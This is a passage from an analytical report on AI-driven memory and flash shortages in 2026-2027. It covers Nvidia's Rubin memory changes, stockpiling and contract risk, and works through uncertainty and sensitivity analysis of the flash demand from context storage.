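The 900,000 wafers a month also look like more than OpenAI's announced plans require. Burch calculates that a 10-gigawatt cluster would need about 3 million GB200 modules and 3 million wafers, which is 28% of a year's supply at the full rate (10.8 million wafers). But Burch also estimates that each module needs half a wafer, which would reduce the total to 1.5 million wafers, or 14%. The method that reproduced the 15 GW estimate gives a higher share, about a third, because 10 GW would take 13% of the world's annual DRAM capacity and OpenAI reportedly wanted 40%.

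Burch suggests that AI companies may be buying up memory to stop people from running models on their own devices, but there are other possible explanations for the figures. OpenAI may expect to have much more than 10 GW by 2029, with more memory in each accelerator. It also had a simpler reason to announce a large number. If makers build more factories because they expect OpenAI's orders, memory becomes cheaper and easier to get, which benefits OpenAI even if it buys only part of what it announced.

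### Why orders can exceed need

During a shortage, suppliers often deliver only part of each order, so customers order more than they need. A company that needs 100 units and expects to receive two-thirds of its order will ask for 150. Others place the same order with two or three suppliers and plan to cancel the extras, a practice called double ordering. If buyers need 100 units in total, factories make 90, and orders total 150, then orders exceed output by 60 units, although the real shortage is 10.

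Stockpiling exaggerates demand in a similar way, though the buyer does receive the chips. If a company uses 100 units of memory a quarter and raises its stock from 50 units to 100, it orders 150 units that quarter. If it lets the stock fall back to 50 in a later quarter, it orders only 50 units, a drop of two-thirds, even though it still uses 100.

TrendForce found stockpiling of this kind in 2026. A shortage of CPUs slowed server assembly in the second quarter, and DRAM piled up at US cloud companies, which kept buying because they expected a shortage in 2027. TrendForce initially estimated that the supply of server memory modules would grow by only 15% to 20% in 2027, much less than shipments of server CPUs. In the servers delayed in 2026, CPUs were scarcer than memory, although memory prices were rising quickly. The cloud companies may well need the stock in 2027, but counting it as demand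 in 2026 exaggerates the extent to which memory limited computing that year.

PC makers changed their plans faster. At the start of October, they were still buying aggressively because they expected tight supply in 2027. By late November, TrendForce (2026) reported that growing stocks of finished products had led some to adjust their 2027 purchasing plans.

Sellers have reason to encourage stockpiling. SanDisk's share price rose by nearly 14% on the day in August when it presented its forecasts for KV cache and its new contracts. In October, its chief executive, David Goeckeler, told investors that customers had underestimated how much flash they needed and were ordering again. Those repeat orders could come from growing use of AI or from stockpiling.

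The last memory glut shows how fast such demand can disappear. PC and phone makers had built up stocks during the pandemic, when sales were high and many chips were scarce. After sales fell in 2022, they used up those stocks before buying more. Micron's revenue fell from $30.8 billion in fiscal 2022 to $15.5 billion in fiscal 2023, and its $8.7 billion profit became a $5.8 billion loss. SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023.

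The elasticity formula helps explain why the fall was so large. With an elasticity of 0.1, a 7% surplus is enough to halve the price, just as a 7% shortage would double it. Customers who stop adding to their stocks can easily create a surplus of that size.

### Whether contracts prevent cancellations

The new agreements protect sellers better, because a customer that has paid in advance or guaranteed a minimum payment loses money if it cancels. But the customer can still gain by cancelling if the market price falls below what it still owes. Suppose it agrees to buy flash at $100 a unit and pays $20 of that in advance, leaving $80 due on delivery. If the market price falls to $60, it saves $20 a unit by giving up the deposit and buying elsewhere. If it no longer needs the flash, it also does better to cancel than to pay $80 for something it can resell for $60.

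An advance payment of 20% therefore deters cancellation only until the price has fallen by 20%. Flash prices more than quadrupled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Falling back to twice their earlier level would mean a drop of more than half. A guarantee covering the full price would hold for longer if the seller enforced it, but a supplier with eight large customers might prefer to renegotiate to keep their future business. Counterpoint Research notes that minimum guarantees have never gone through a real downturn in the flash market.

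The order cuts by Chinese cloud companies in late 2026 give some support to the sellers' argument. The companies cut DRAM orders that long-term contracts did not cover. But DRAM prices were still rising then, so customers with contracts had little reason to break them. SanDisk's customers also look able to pay, since the company says 95% of those with agreements have investment-grade credit ratings.

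Even an unbreakable contract shows only how much memory a customer expected to need when it signed. If the customer overestimated, it still receives the chips, stores them and buys fewer later. The contract protects the supplier's revenue for a few years, but the surplus still reduces demand from buyers without contracts, who account for half of SanDisk's expected shipments in fiscal 2027. In late November, TrendForce warned of a growing risk that DRAM contract prices would fall in 2028, when many of the new agreements will still be in force.

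## Hardware plans changed because memory was short

Analysts attribute several changes in Nvidia's plans for 2026 and 2027 to a memory shortage. They cut their estimates of 2026 Rubin GPU output by 19% to 25%, partly because HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, was slow to pass its tests. Older GPUs could replace nearly all the missing chips, but they are slower, so the loss of computing power was probably closer to 10%. TrendForce reports that Nvidia halved the CPU memory in Vera Rubin racks because supply was limited.

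### Why new HBM has to pass tests with the GPU

An operator can replace a faulty module of ordinary server memory, but not the HBM in a GPU. A Rubin GPU has eight HBM stacks beside its processor. If one fails after packaging, the manufacturer may have to throw away the processor and the seven good stacks too. Nvidia therefore tests each memory maker's HBM before using it in volume. Each stack has to exchange data over 2,048 connections at full speed without errors or overheating. Because the makers' designs differ, each maker has to pass the tests separately.

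The industry standard for HBM4 starts at 6.4 gigabits per second (Gbps) for each connection. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia refutes reports of HBM4 mass production delay* describes a TrendForce report that Nvidia asked for more than 11 Gbps. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron reportedly all had to change their designs, delaying mass production by at least a quarter. Nvidia denied any delay.

Even after a design passes, a low yield limits supply. A high speed requirement lowers the yield because chips from the same production line vary in how fast they can run. If 50 of every 100 stacks run reliably at 11 Gbps and 65 do at 9 Gbps, a customer that accepts the lower speed gets 30% more stacks.

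Nvidia later lowered the speed. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) reports that in September the company changed Rubin's published HBM bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB per second. With eight stacks of 2,048 connections each, the required speed per connection falls from 10.7 to 9.4 Gbps. The capacity stayed at 288 GB.

Nvidia did not announce the change, and the HBM4 shortage may not be the reason for it. The same revision cut the speed of NVLink, which connects GPUs in a rack, by 17%. NVLink does not depend on HBM, and a limit on power or heat could explain both cuts.

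The changes to the eight-GPU Rubin server are a stronger hint of a yield problem. According to Nexithon Technologies, the server lost 300 GB of HBM, or about 37 GB per GPU, which is close to the 36 GB in one stack. Nvidia may be using GPUs with seven working stacks in these servers instead of discarding them. Losing one stack and running the others at the lower speed would reduce bandwidth by 24%, close to the reported 26%.

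### How many Rubin GPUs were lost

Three forecasters lowered their estimates of Rubin output for 2026. TrendForce published shares of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments instead of chip numbers, but its shares and growth rates together imply a cut of about 25%.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Earlier estimate | New estimate | Cut | Causes named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeyBanc | April | 2 million | 1.5 million | 25% | HBM4 approval |
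| TrendForce | April | 29% of shipments | 22% of shipments | about 25% | HBM4 approval, new network chips, power use, liquid cooling |
| Nomura | November | 2.02 million | 1.63 million | 19% | HBM4 yields, TSMC's packaging capacity, cooling |

Osipov reports in *Nvidia could drastically cut back on new chip production* that KeyBanc's analyst blamed problems at SK Hynix and, to a lesser extent, Micron. The missing 500,000 GPUs would have used 4 million HBM4 stacks, or 0.14 EB of memory. Nomura's figures, which EconoTimes reports, also include Rubin Ultra, the next version of the chip.

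Only KeyBanc attributes its whole cut to memory. The other two do not separate the effect of each cause, and the effects can overlap. For example, if a forecast fell from 2 million GPUs to 1.6 million, and HBM4 supply limited output to 1.6 million while cooling problems limited it to 1.7 million, unlimited HBM4 would add only 100,000 GPUs. The cuts of 19% to 25% are therefore closer to an upper limit on the effect of HBM4 than to an estimate of it.

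### What Nvidia said about the schedule

Nvidia consistently denied that Rubin was late. In January, a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that HBM4 suppliers were on track for production shipments in the second half of the year. In July, Jensen Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Production shipments began in August, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). In November, Nvidia described its roadmap as "on track".

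These statements are consistent with the banks' estimates, because Nvidia was talking about when shipments would start, while KeyBanc and Nomura were estimating how many GPUs it would make by December. Production can start on time even with a fifth fewer chips than planned. Sales in the first full quarter were also close to Nvidia's August forecast, though by August the company knew how much HBM4 it was likely to receive.

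On the August call, Nvidia also said that customers' forecasts suggested its revenue would double in fiscal 2028 (roughly calendar 2027), but that it expected growth of only about 70% because supply was limited. Revenue would then be 15% below what those forecasts implied. In November, the company raised its growth forecast to 75%, which reduces the gap to about 12%.

The gap reflects every kind of supply limit, and customers' forecasts may include the over-ordering common in shortages. When Joe Moore of Morgan Stanley asked Huang what the main constraint was, Huang talked about demand, land, power, buildings and the supply chain in general. He mentioned Nvidia's work with memory suppliers but did not single out memory. Colette Kress, then chief financial officer, said more about memory, mostly as a cost. She expected its price to help push gross margin (the share of revenue left after production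 costs) from 75% to between 71% and 72% by the January quarter.

### Blackwell GPUs in place of Rubin

In April, TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026) cut Rubin's expected share of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments from 29% to 22%. Its forecast for growth in total high-end shipments fell only slightly, from 26.8% to about 26%, because it expected Blackwell's share to rise from 61% to 71%. TrendForce linked a fall in shipments of Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, to uncertainty over sales to China, and the increase in Blackwell made up for most of that fall too.

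The table converts these shares into chips and then into computing power. Osipov says Vera Rubin servers are 3.3 times faster than Blackwell Ultra servers, so a Rubin GPU counts as 3.3 Blackwells. A Hopper GPU counts as 0.4 of a Blackwell, which is an assumption.

| | Chips, earlier forecast (2025 total = 100) | Chips, April forecast | Computing power, earlier forecast | Computing power, April forecast |
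|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 36.8 | 27.7 | 121.4 | 91.4 |
| Blackwell | 77.3 | 89.5 | 77.3 | 89.5 |
| Hopper | 12.7 | 8.8 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Total | 126.8 | 126.0 | 203.8 | 184.4 |

The number of chips falls by 0.6%, but computing power falls by 9.5%. If Rubin is only twice as fast as Blackwell on a customer's workload, the loss of computing power is about 5%. The difference between the chips is much larger on some measures. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin has 30 times the throughput per megawatt of Grace Blackwell Ultra, which matters most to operators short of electricity. However fast Rubin is, the loss cannot exceed about 25%, because that is how much Rubin output falls.

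Replacing Rubin with Blackwell saves little HBM. The B300, one of the main Blackwell models in TrendForce's forecast, has 288 GB, the same as Rubin, but uses the older HBM3E. In 2026, approved HBM4 was therefore scarce, on top of the general HBM shortage. Nvidia could work around the lack of HBM4 because makers were still producing HBM3E.

### Half the CPU memory in each rack

Each Vera Rubin module combines one Vera CPU with two Rubin GPUs. The original design allowed up to 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X per CPU, three times as much as the previous generation, according to TrendForce. In June, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026) reported that Nvidia had decided to halve this amount, which would reduce the memory in a rack from 54 TB to 27 TB. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron's preliminary plans for 2027 would give Nvidia only about 60% of the LPDDR it needed.

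A fixed supply of memory limits the number of modules:

**Most modules that can ship = memory supplied ÷ memory per module**

With 60% of the planned memory, Nvidia could equip only 60% of the planned modules at their original capacity. If it halved the capacity of each module, the same memory would be enough for 120% of them, so Nvidia could ship every planned rack and have some memory left. An analyst who treated 54 TB per rack as fixed would wrongly predict a 40% cut in shipments.

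Nvidia also wants to sell racks that contain only Vera CPUs, and these need LPDDR too. Halving the memory in the GPU modules while leaving the CPU racks with their full memory closes the gap only if the CPU racks account for no more than a fifth of the original requirement. If their share is larger, Nvidia would have to reduce the memory in the CPU racks as well or ship fewer of them. In August, Nvidia said it expected its CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028, citing customer demand and an "improving supply outlook".

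TrendForce emphasises that the cut does not reduce Nvidia's total demand for memory. While suppliers ration LPDDR, Nvidia will probably use everything they allocate, whether in fewer racks with 54 TB or more racks with 27 TB. Multiplying the number of racks by the memory in each would then give the amount supplied, which is a poor estimate of how much Nvidia would have bought without the shortage.

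Cost gave Nvidia another reason to make the change. The brokerage GF Securities, cited by TrendForce, estimated that the LPDDR5X for a VR200 system, apparently a full rack, would cost $1.2 million before the cut and $586,000 after it. The saving is about 8% of the $7.5 million rack price implied by TrendForce's revenue forecasts. GF Securities also estimated that cutting capacity to a quarter of the original would lower the cost to $293,000. If Nvidia keeps the smaller capacity once LPDDR5X is plentiful again, cost probably mattered more than TrendForce's explanation suggests.

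Customers lose some performance. The design now allows 375 GB of CPU memory for each GPU, down from 750 GB. When KV cache overflows from HBM, less of it fits in CPU memory, so software has to move it to flash sooner or compute it again. A DRAM shortage can therefore increase demand for flash. The effect is small here because the missing 27 TB of CPU memory is only about 2% of the 1,152 TB of context storage in Citi's estimate.

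TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that cloud companies and server makers also reduced the capacity of standard memory modules in their servers in the first half of 2026. Several cloud companies were considering using less HBM in the AI chips they design.

### Less HBM in the next GPU

Nvidia may make the same trade with HBM in Rubin Ultra, which it plans to release in 2027. Until mid-2026, the design used HBM4E, an improved version of HBM4, in stacks of 12 DRAM layers. According to TrendForce, Nvidia then began to consider stacks of eight layers and a return to ordinary HBM4, because the DRAM shortage limits how many wafers makers can assign to HBM and because nobody yet knows when 12-layer HBM4E will pass its tests. TrendForce expects HBM output in bits to grow by 50% to 60% in 2027, which would still be too little to meet demand.

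The DRAM in two 12-layer stacks is enough for three 8-layer stacks. If Nvidia keeps the same number of stacks per GPU, the same DRAM could equip 50% more GPUs, each with a third less memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* gives 192 GB as the smallest version tested, two-thirds of what a Rubin GPU has now.

The extra GPUs would help with work limited by speed but do little for work limited by memory capacity. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, notes that cloud companies may have to reconsider how many GPUs a large model needs. A model with 1,600 GB of weights fits on six GPUs with 288 GB each but needs nine with 192 GB, so a customer with 50% more GPUs could run no more copies of the model than before. Each copy would still have more processors and more bandwidth, because a stack's bandwidth depends on its connections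 and their speed, which can stay the same when the stack has fewer layers.

Nvidia had not chosen a final design when TrendForce reported in August. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported that Nvidia was leaning towards eight layers. TrendForce thinks Nvidia's main aim is faster memory, with a larger number of GPUs secondary.

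Not every change to Rubin Ultra was due to a memory shortage. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) describes a delay to the chip's new rack. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributes the delay to problems with a circuit board.

### Flash and hard disks

All of these design changes involve HBM or other DRAM, so they are not evidence that a shortage of flash or hard disks has delayed an AI cluster. The nearest equivalent in storage came in late 2025, when cloud companies switched from scarce hard disks to more expensive QLC SSDs.

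A shortage of flash would also be harder to detect from outside. Nvidia cannot finish a GPU without HBM, so an HBM shortage reduces the number of GPUs it ships. An operator that receives half the context storage it ordered can still switch on the rack, keep KV cache for less time and recompute more of it. The cluster opens on schedule but serves fewer users per GPU, and outsiders rarely see that figure.

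## How errors in each input change the answer

On plausible inputs, Vera Rubin racks could need 6 to 120 EB of flash for context storage in 2027, or about 0.5% to 15% of world output. More than half of that uncertainty comes from the adoption rate, the input with the least evidence.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes uncertainty analysis from sensitivity analysis, which modellers often confuse. An uncertainty analysis measures how far off a result could be. A sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs cause that uncertainty, so an analyst needs one to decide what to research next.

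### Ranges for 2027

The ranges in the table are illustrative, and no forecaster has published them as a set. Each middle value is roughly the geometric mean of the low and high values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin racks shipped | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Context storage per rack | 600 TB | 850 TB | 1,200 TB |
| Adoption rate | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| World flash output | 800 EB | 1,000 EB | 1,240 EB |

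The high figure for racks is Citi's. The low figure is slightly more than half of the 75,000 NVL72 racks of all models that Nomura expects. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates* (2026) forecasts that Vera Rubin will account for most of the year's shipments, so a figure much below 40,000 would be hard to reconcile with the two forecasts taken together.

The capacity range runs from 600 TB per compute rack, which corresponds to one 9,600 TB storage rack for each pod of 16 compute racks, to 1,200 TB, which corresponds to two. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Ramp Up Pushes 512Gb TLC NAND Spot Price Back* also gives 9,600 TB per pod, while *Storage Wars* (Bajarin, 2026) gives 1,152 TB per NVL72. The range has to cover the average across all buyers who install context storage, which one customer with three storage racks per pod hardly changes.

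The adoption range is based mostly on judgement. Citi assumed 100%, and buyers have a reason to install context storage because NVIDIA promises up to five times as many tokens per second as with traditional storage. TrendForce expected the five largest North American cloud companies to buy about 60% of NVIDIA's racks in 2026. If none of them installed context storage and about 60% of the other buyers did, adoption would be close to 25%.

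The range for world output comes from Tom's Hardware and Citi, and two other estimates fall within it. GMT8 Press' *From "cyclical commodities" to "strategic core assets"* reports a JPMorgan forecast that data-centre SSDs will exceed 500 EB in 2026 and make up 43% of flash demand, which implies a total of about 1,160 EB. Dolphin Research equates 44.8 EB with 4% to 5% of supply in 2025, which implies roughly 900 to 1,120 EB. Both estimates are for years before 2027. If output in 2026 was near 1,160 EB and grows by 27.5%, it will reach about 1,480 EB in 2027, so the high value of 1,240 EB may be too low.

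With the ranges as they stand, the smallest and largest results are:

**40,000 × 600 TB × 0.25 = 6 EB, or 0.5% of 1,240 EB**

**100,000 × 1,200 TB × 1 = 120 EB, or 15% of 800 EB**

The largest demand is 20 times the smallest, and the largest share is 31 times the smallest.

### Changing one input at a time

A common test is to set one input to its low and then its high value while holding the others at their middle values. With all four at their middle values, demand is 26.8 EB and the share is 2.7%.

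| Input changed | Demand at low value (EB) | Demand at high value (EB) | Share at low value | Share at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 13.4 | 53.6 | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Racks shipped | 17.0 | 42.5 | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| Storage per rack | 18.9 | 37.8 | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| World output | 26.8 | 26.8 | 3.3% | 2.2% |

A 10% increase in racks, storage per rack or adoption raises demand by 10%. Adoption has the largest effect in the table only because there is so little evidence about it. If Nvidia published the adoption rate, the rack forecast would become the main source of error.

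No share in the table exceeds 5.4%, although the inputs together allow 15%, because the table changes only one input at a time. Saltelli and colleagues criticise this kind of test for missing combinations of inputs, and calculate that with ten inputs it leaves more than 99.75% of them unexplored. The test does rank the inputs correctly when they are multiplied together, since raising adoption from 25% to 100% multiplies demand by four whatever the other values are. But the test greatly understates how far off the answer could be when several inputs are wrong at once.

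### Why errors in a product add as logarithms

If a forecaster overestimates racks by 20% and storage per rack by 20%, demand comes out 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). The percentages don't add up, but their logarithms do, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

**ln(share) = ln(racks) + ln(storage per rack) + ln(adoption rate) − ln(world output)**

On this scale, halving and doubling a number are equal steps in opposite directions, which suits inputs that could be wrong by a factor of two. The UN's climate panel, IPCC (2019), gives a simpler rule for combining percentage errors in its guidance on national greenhouse gas inventories, but says the rule is reasonably accurate only for errors below about 30% and does not apply to division. The rule doesn't fit this estimate because the adoption range is far wider than 30% and calculating a share requires division.

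Adding the four logarithmic ranges gives the full factor of 31. That would be a fair measure of the uncertainty if every input were likely to be at its worst value in the same year. When errors are unrelated, some of them cancel, since racks may fall short in a year when adoption turns out high. NIST's *Combining uncertainty components*, from the US standards institute, gives the usual rule for a product, which is to add the squares of the relative uncertainties and take the square root. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *expected value and uncertainty without full monte carlo*, gives the version for wide ranges:

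**Highest ÷ lowest result = e^√(sum of squared log ranges)**

Here a log range is the natural logarithm of an input's high value divided by its low value. The formula assumes that each input follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) and that every range covers the same central portion of its distribution, such as the middle 90%. Slob (1994) points out in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models* that a desk calculator is enough for models of this kind.

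| Input | High ÷ low | Log range | Log range squared | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 4.00 | 1.386 | 1.922 | 56% |
| Racks shipped | 2.50 | 0.916 | 0.840 | 24% |
| Storage per rack | 2.00 | 0.693 | 0.480 | 14% |
| World output | 1.55 | 0.438 | 0.192 | 6% |

The squares add up to 3.434. The square root is 1.853, and e^1.853 is 6.4. If each range covers the middle 90% of likely values, the share has a 90% chance of lying between about 1.1% and 6.8%, and demand of lying between 11 and 66 EB. The range for the share is much narrower than 0.5% to 15%, but only if the errors are unrelated.

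Each percentage in the last column is the fraction of the variance (the squared spread on the logarithmic scale) that would disappear if that input were known exactly. Knowing adoption exactly would reduce the range of the share from a factor of 6.4 to 3.4, while knowing world output exactly would reduce it only to 6.1.

If the five large cloud companies keep buying about 60% of the racks, an analyst could learn much about adoption just by finding out whether they install shared flash for KV cache. Adoption is at least 60% if all five do and at most 40% if none do. Either result would narrow the range of the share to a factor of about 3.8.

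Published estimates differ mostly in their rack counts. For 2026, Dolphin Research calculated 44.8 EB from 39,000 racks, and Citi calculated 34.6 EB from 30,000. The 30% difference comes entirely from the number of racks, because both estimates use 1,152 TB per rack. Both use fixed values for storage per rack and adoption, although these two inputs account for 70% of the squared log range for 2027. Close agreement between such estimates is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

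The breakdown depends on the chosen ranges. The low value for capacity leaves out the smallest reading of Nvidia's storage rack, which would give 300 TB per compute rack. If 300 TB were the low value, capacity and adoption would each account for 39% of the total, and racks for only 17%. Raising the high value for world output to 1,480 EB would change the breakdown less, with output accounting for 10% and adoption for 53%. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may adjust input ranges until the result looks acceptable, so an analyst should decide on the ranges and the reasons for them before calculating.

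### Why a shortfall is more fragile than a share

A 1% error in demand changes a share of supply by 1%. It can change a shortfall by far more, as with TrendForce's sufficiency ratio. Suppose demand is 104.5 and supply is 100, which is close to the flash deficit TrendForce reported for 2026. The shortfall is 4.5. If true demand is 1% higher, it is 105.5, and the shortfall grows to about 5.5, an increase of 23%. In general:

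**Percentage error in shortfall = percentage error in demand × demand ÷ shortfall**

Here demand divided by the shortfall is 104.5 ÷ 4.5, or about 23. The smaller the shortfall, the larger this multiplier.

The IPCC's rule for sums and differences combines errors in absolute units. If demand and supply are each uncertain by 3%, their errors are 3.1 and 3.0 units, and the combined error is √(3.1² + 3.0²) = 4.3. The shortfall is then 4.5 ± 4.3, so it could range from almost zero to nearly twice the estimate. The same two 3% errors would make a share uncertain by only about 4%. The IPCC warns about this problem for countries where forests absorb nearly as much greenhouse gas as other sources emit, because a percentage error in the small net total means very little.

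The calculation also assumes that the errors in demand and supply are unrelated. If a research firm overestimates both by 3% because it used the same faulty shipment data, the errors nearly cancel. If it overestimates one and underestimates the other, the errors add up to about 6 units.

Context storage is uncertain enough to decide the matter by itself. With world output at 1,240 EB, demand of 6 to 120 EB is 0.5% to 10% of the market. Suppose the 104.5 units of demand include 5 units for context storage:

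| Context storage | All other demand | Total demand | Supply | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 99.5 | 104.5 | 100 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 99.5 | 109.5 | 100 | 9.5 |

The result ranges from no shortage at the low end to a shortage more than twice the original estimate at the high end. Two analysts who agree on flash demand from phones, PCs and ordinary servers could still disagree about whether flash will be short. TrendForce's forecast surplus for 2027 is open to the same error if the surplus is only a few per cent.

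### Simulating the estimate

A Monte Carlo simulation like the one Epoch AI used for component shares can replace the formula. One draw might combine 55,000 racks, 900 TB per rack, 40% adoption and output of 1,100 EB, which gives demand of 19.8 EB, or 1.8% of output.

The shape chosen for each distribution has little effect on the result here. When data are limited, the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997), written for its risk assessments, recommends the widest distribution consistent with what is known. A lognormal curve for adoption would put one draw in twenty above 100%, which is impossible. If instead every value within each range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of shares runs from 1.1% to 6.5%, almost the same as before.

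EPA also advises analysts to mark where a single-figure estimate falls among the simulated results. Citi's 9.3% would be above the 99th percentile, because Citi used the highest values for racks and adoption and nearly the highest for storage per rack. That ranking assumes the inputs vary independently, which is doubtful for racks and storage per rack.

### When inputs move together

If a supplier problem moves a rack from December 2027 to January 2028, its context storage moves too, and the rack count already reflects that. But a late start also means that more of the year's racks ship in the last few weeks, and some of their owners will not install storage until the following year, so adoption measured within the year falls along with the number of racks. Because both errors push demand in the same direction, drawing rack count and adoption independently makes the range too narrow.

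Errors in different years, by contrast, partly cancel. When deliveries slip into the next year, as EconoTimes reports for late 2026, a low figure for one year goes with a higher figure for the next, so the two-year total is less uncertain than it would be if the years were independent.

When flash output is low, prices rise, some buyers install one storage rack instead of two, and others install none. Storage per rack and adoption then fall together, which widens the range of demand. Because demand falls along with output, though, demand as a share of output changes less.

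The largest share in the illustration, 15%, leaves out this response to price. It holds only if every buyer installs 1,200 TB per rack in a year when the world makes only 800 EB. If high prices cut the average to 600 TB per rack and adoption to 50%, 100,000 racks would need 30 EB, less than 4% of output.

Large rack shipments can raise the price of flash. Storage per rack and adoption would then be lower when shipments are higher, which narrows the range of both demand and the share. A shortage of HBM could also narrow these ranges by reducing the number of racks while increasing the flash each one needs, for example if Nvidia adopts the lower-memory Rubin Ultra designs that Li describes. The effect on 2027 is probably small, since TrendForce expects Rubin Ultra to make up only a small part of that year's racks.

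The next table gives the size of each effect if the correlation between linked inputs is 0.5 in either direction. A correlation of 1 means that two inputs always rise and fall together, and −1 that they always move in opposite directions. For each pair of linked inputs, the calculation adds this term to the sum of squares:

**2 × correlation × first log range × second log range**

The term is negative if the two inputs have opposite effects on the result, as adoption and world output do on the share. For racks and adoption, it is 2 × 0.5 × 0.916 × 1.386 = 1.27, which raises the total for the share from 3.43 to 4.70. In the last two rows, storage per rack and adoption also have a correlation of 0.5.

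| Assumed link | Demand: high ÷ low, middle 90% | Share: high ÷ low, middle 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Late racks: fewer racks, lower adoption | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| Scarce flash: lower output, less storage per rack, lower adoption | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Many racks: less storage per rack, lower adoption | 4.6 | 4.8 |

The figure of 0.5 is invented, and no published data would allow a better one. When such data are lacking, EPA recommends testing a range of assumed correlations and reporting how much the answer changes. Here the factor for the share varies widely, from 4.8 to 8.7. All three links probably operate at once, so the result that assumes independence may not be far wrong, but only because the errors happen to offset each other.

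A correlation between inputs makes little difference when those inputs have little influence on the total. In an IPCC example on methane from dairy manure, allowing for such a correlation changed the uncertainty from 37.2% to 36.4%. But racks and adoption account for 80% of the squared log range in the flash estimate, so a correlation between them matters.

Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues call it a myth that analysts can safely ignore dependence between inputs (*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, 2004). When the relationship between inputs is unknown, they recommend calculating limits that hold for every possible relationship. For context storage, those limits are the original 6 to 120 EB. No correlation can push the result outside them as long as every input stays within its range, although some combinations near the limits are very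 unlikely.

Scenarios are a practical compromise, and Bajarin's full report uses pessimistic, middle and optimistic ones for flash demand. Combining the lowest value of every input into a pessimistic case amounts to assuming that the inputs are perfectly correlated. A more realistic scenario starts from a cause, such as an HBM delay or a doubling of flash prices, and changes each input in the direction the cause would push it.

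### A procedure for making or checking an estimate

1. **Define the quantity.** Give the year and the exact equipment. Dolphin Research estimates that each Vera Rubin rack needs about 850 TB of other SSDs as well as 1,152 TB of context storage. An estimate that includes them is 74% higher than one that doesn't, even if both analysts agree on every number.

2. **Trace each input to its origin.** If three articles give 1,152 TB because all three multiplied Jensen Huang's 16 TB per GPU by 72, count them as one source.

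3. **Write down a low, middle and high value for each input, with a reason.** Do this before calculating the result. Label any value that rests only on judgement, and include the adoption rate even if the original estimate left it out.

4. **Calculate the middle result and both extremes.** Then square the log ranges to find the input with the largest effect, and look for better evidence on that one first. An input that contributes only a few per cent can stay at its middle value.

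5. **Compare the result with something known.** At the $7.5 million per rack implied by TrendForce's revenue forecasts, 100,000 Vera Rubin racks would cost $750 billion. TrendForce expects the value of all NVL72 racks in 2027, including older models, to be just over $710 billion. Citi's rack count is therefore probably too high, unless the price is lower than this estimate.

6. **Ask which inputs share a cause.** Write down whether each link widens or narrows the range, and recalculate with weak and strong correlations. Run a simulation only if its answer would differ enough from the simple formula to matter.

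7. **If the claim concerns a shortage, recalculate the shortfall at both ends of the range and state the price.** When the sign changes between the two ends, the estimate cannot establish whether there will be a shortage, however precise its middle value looks.
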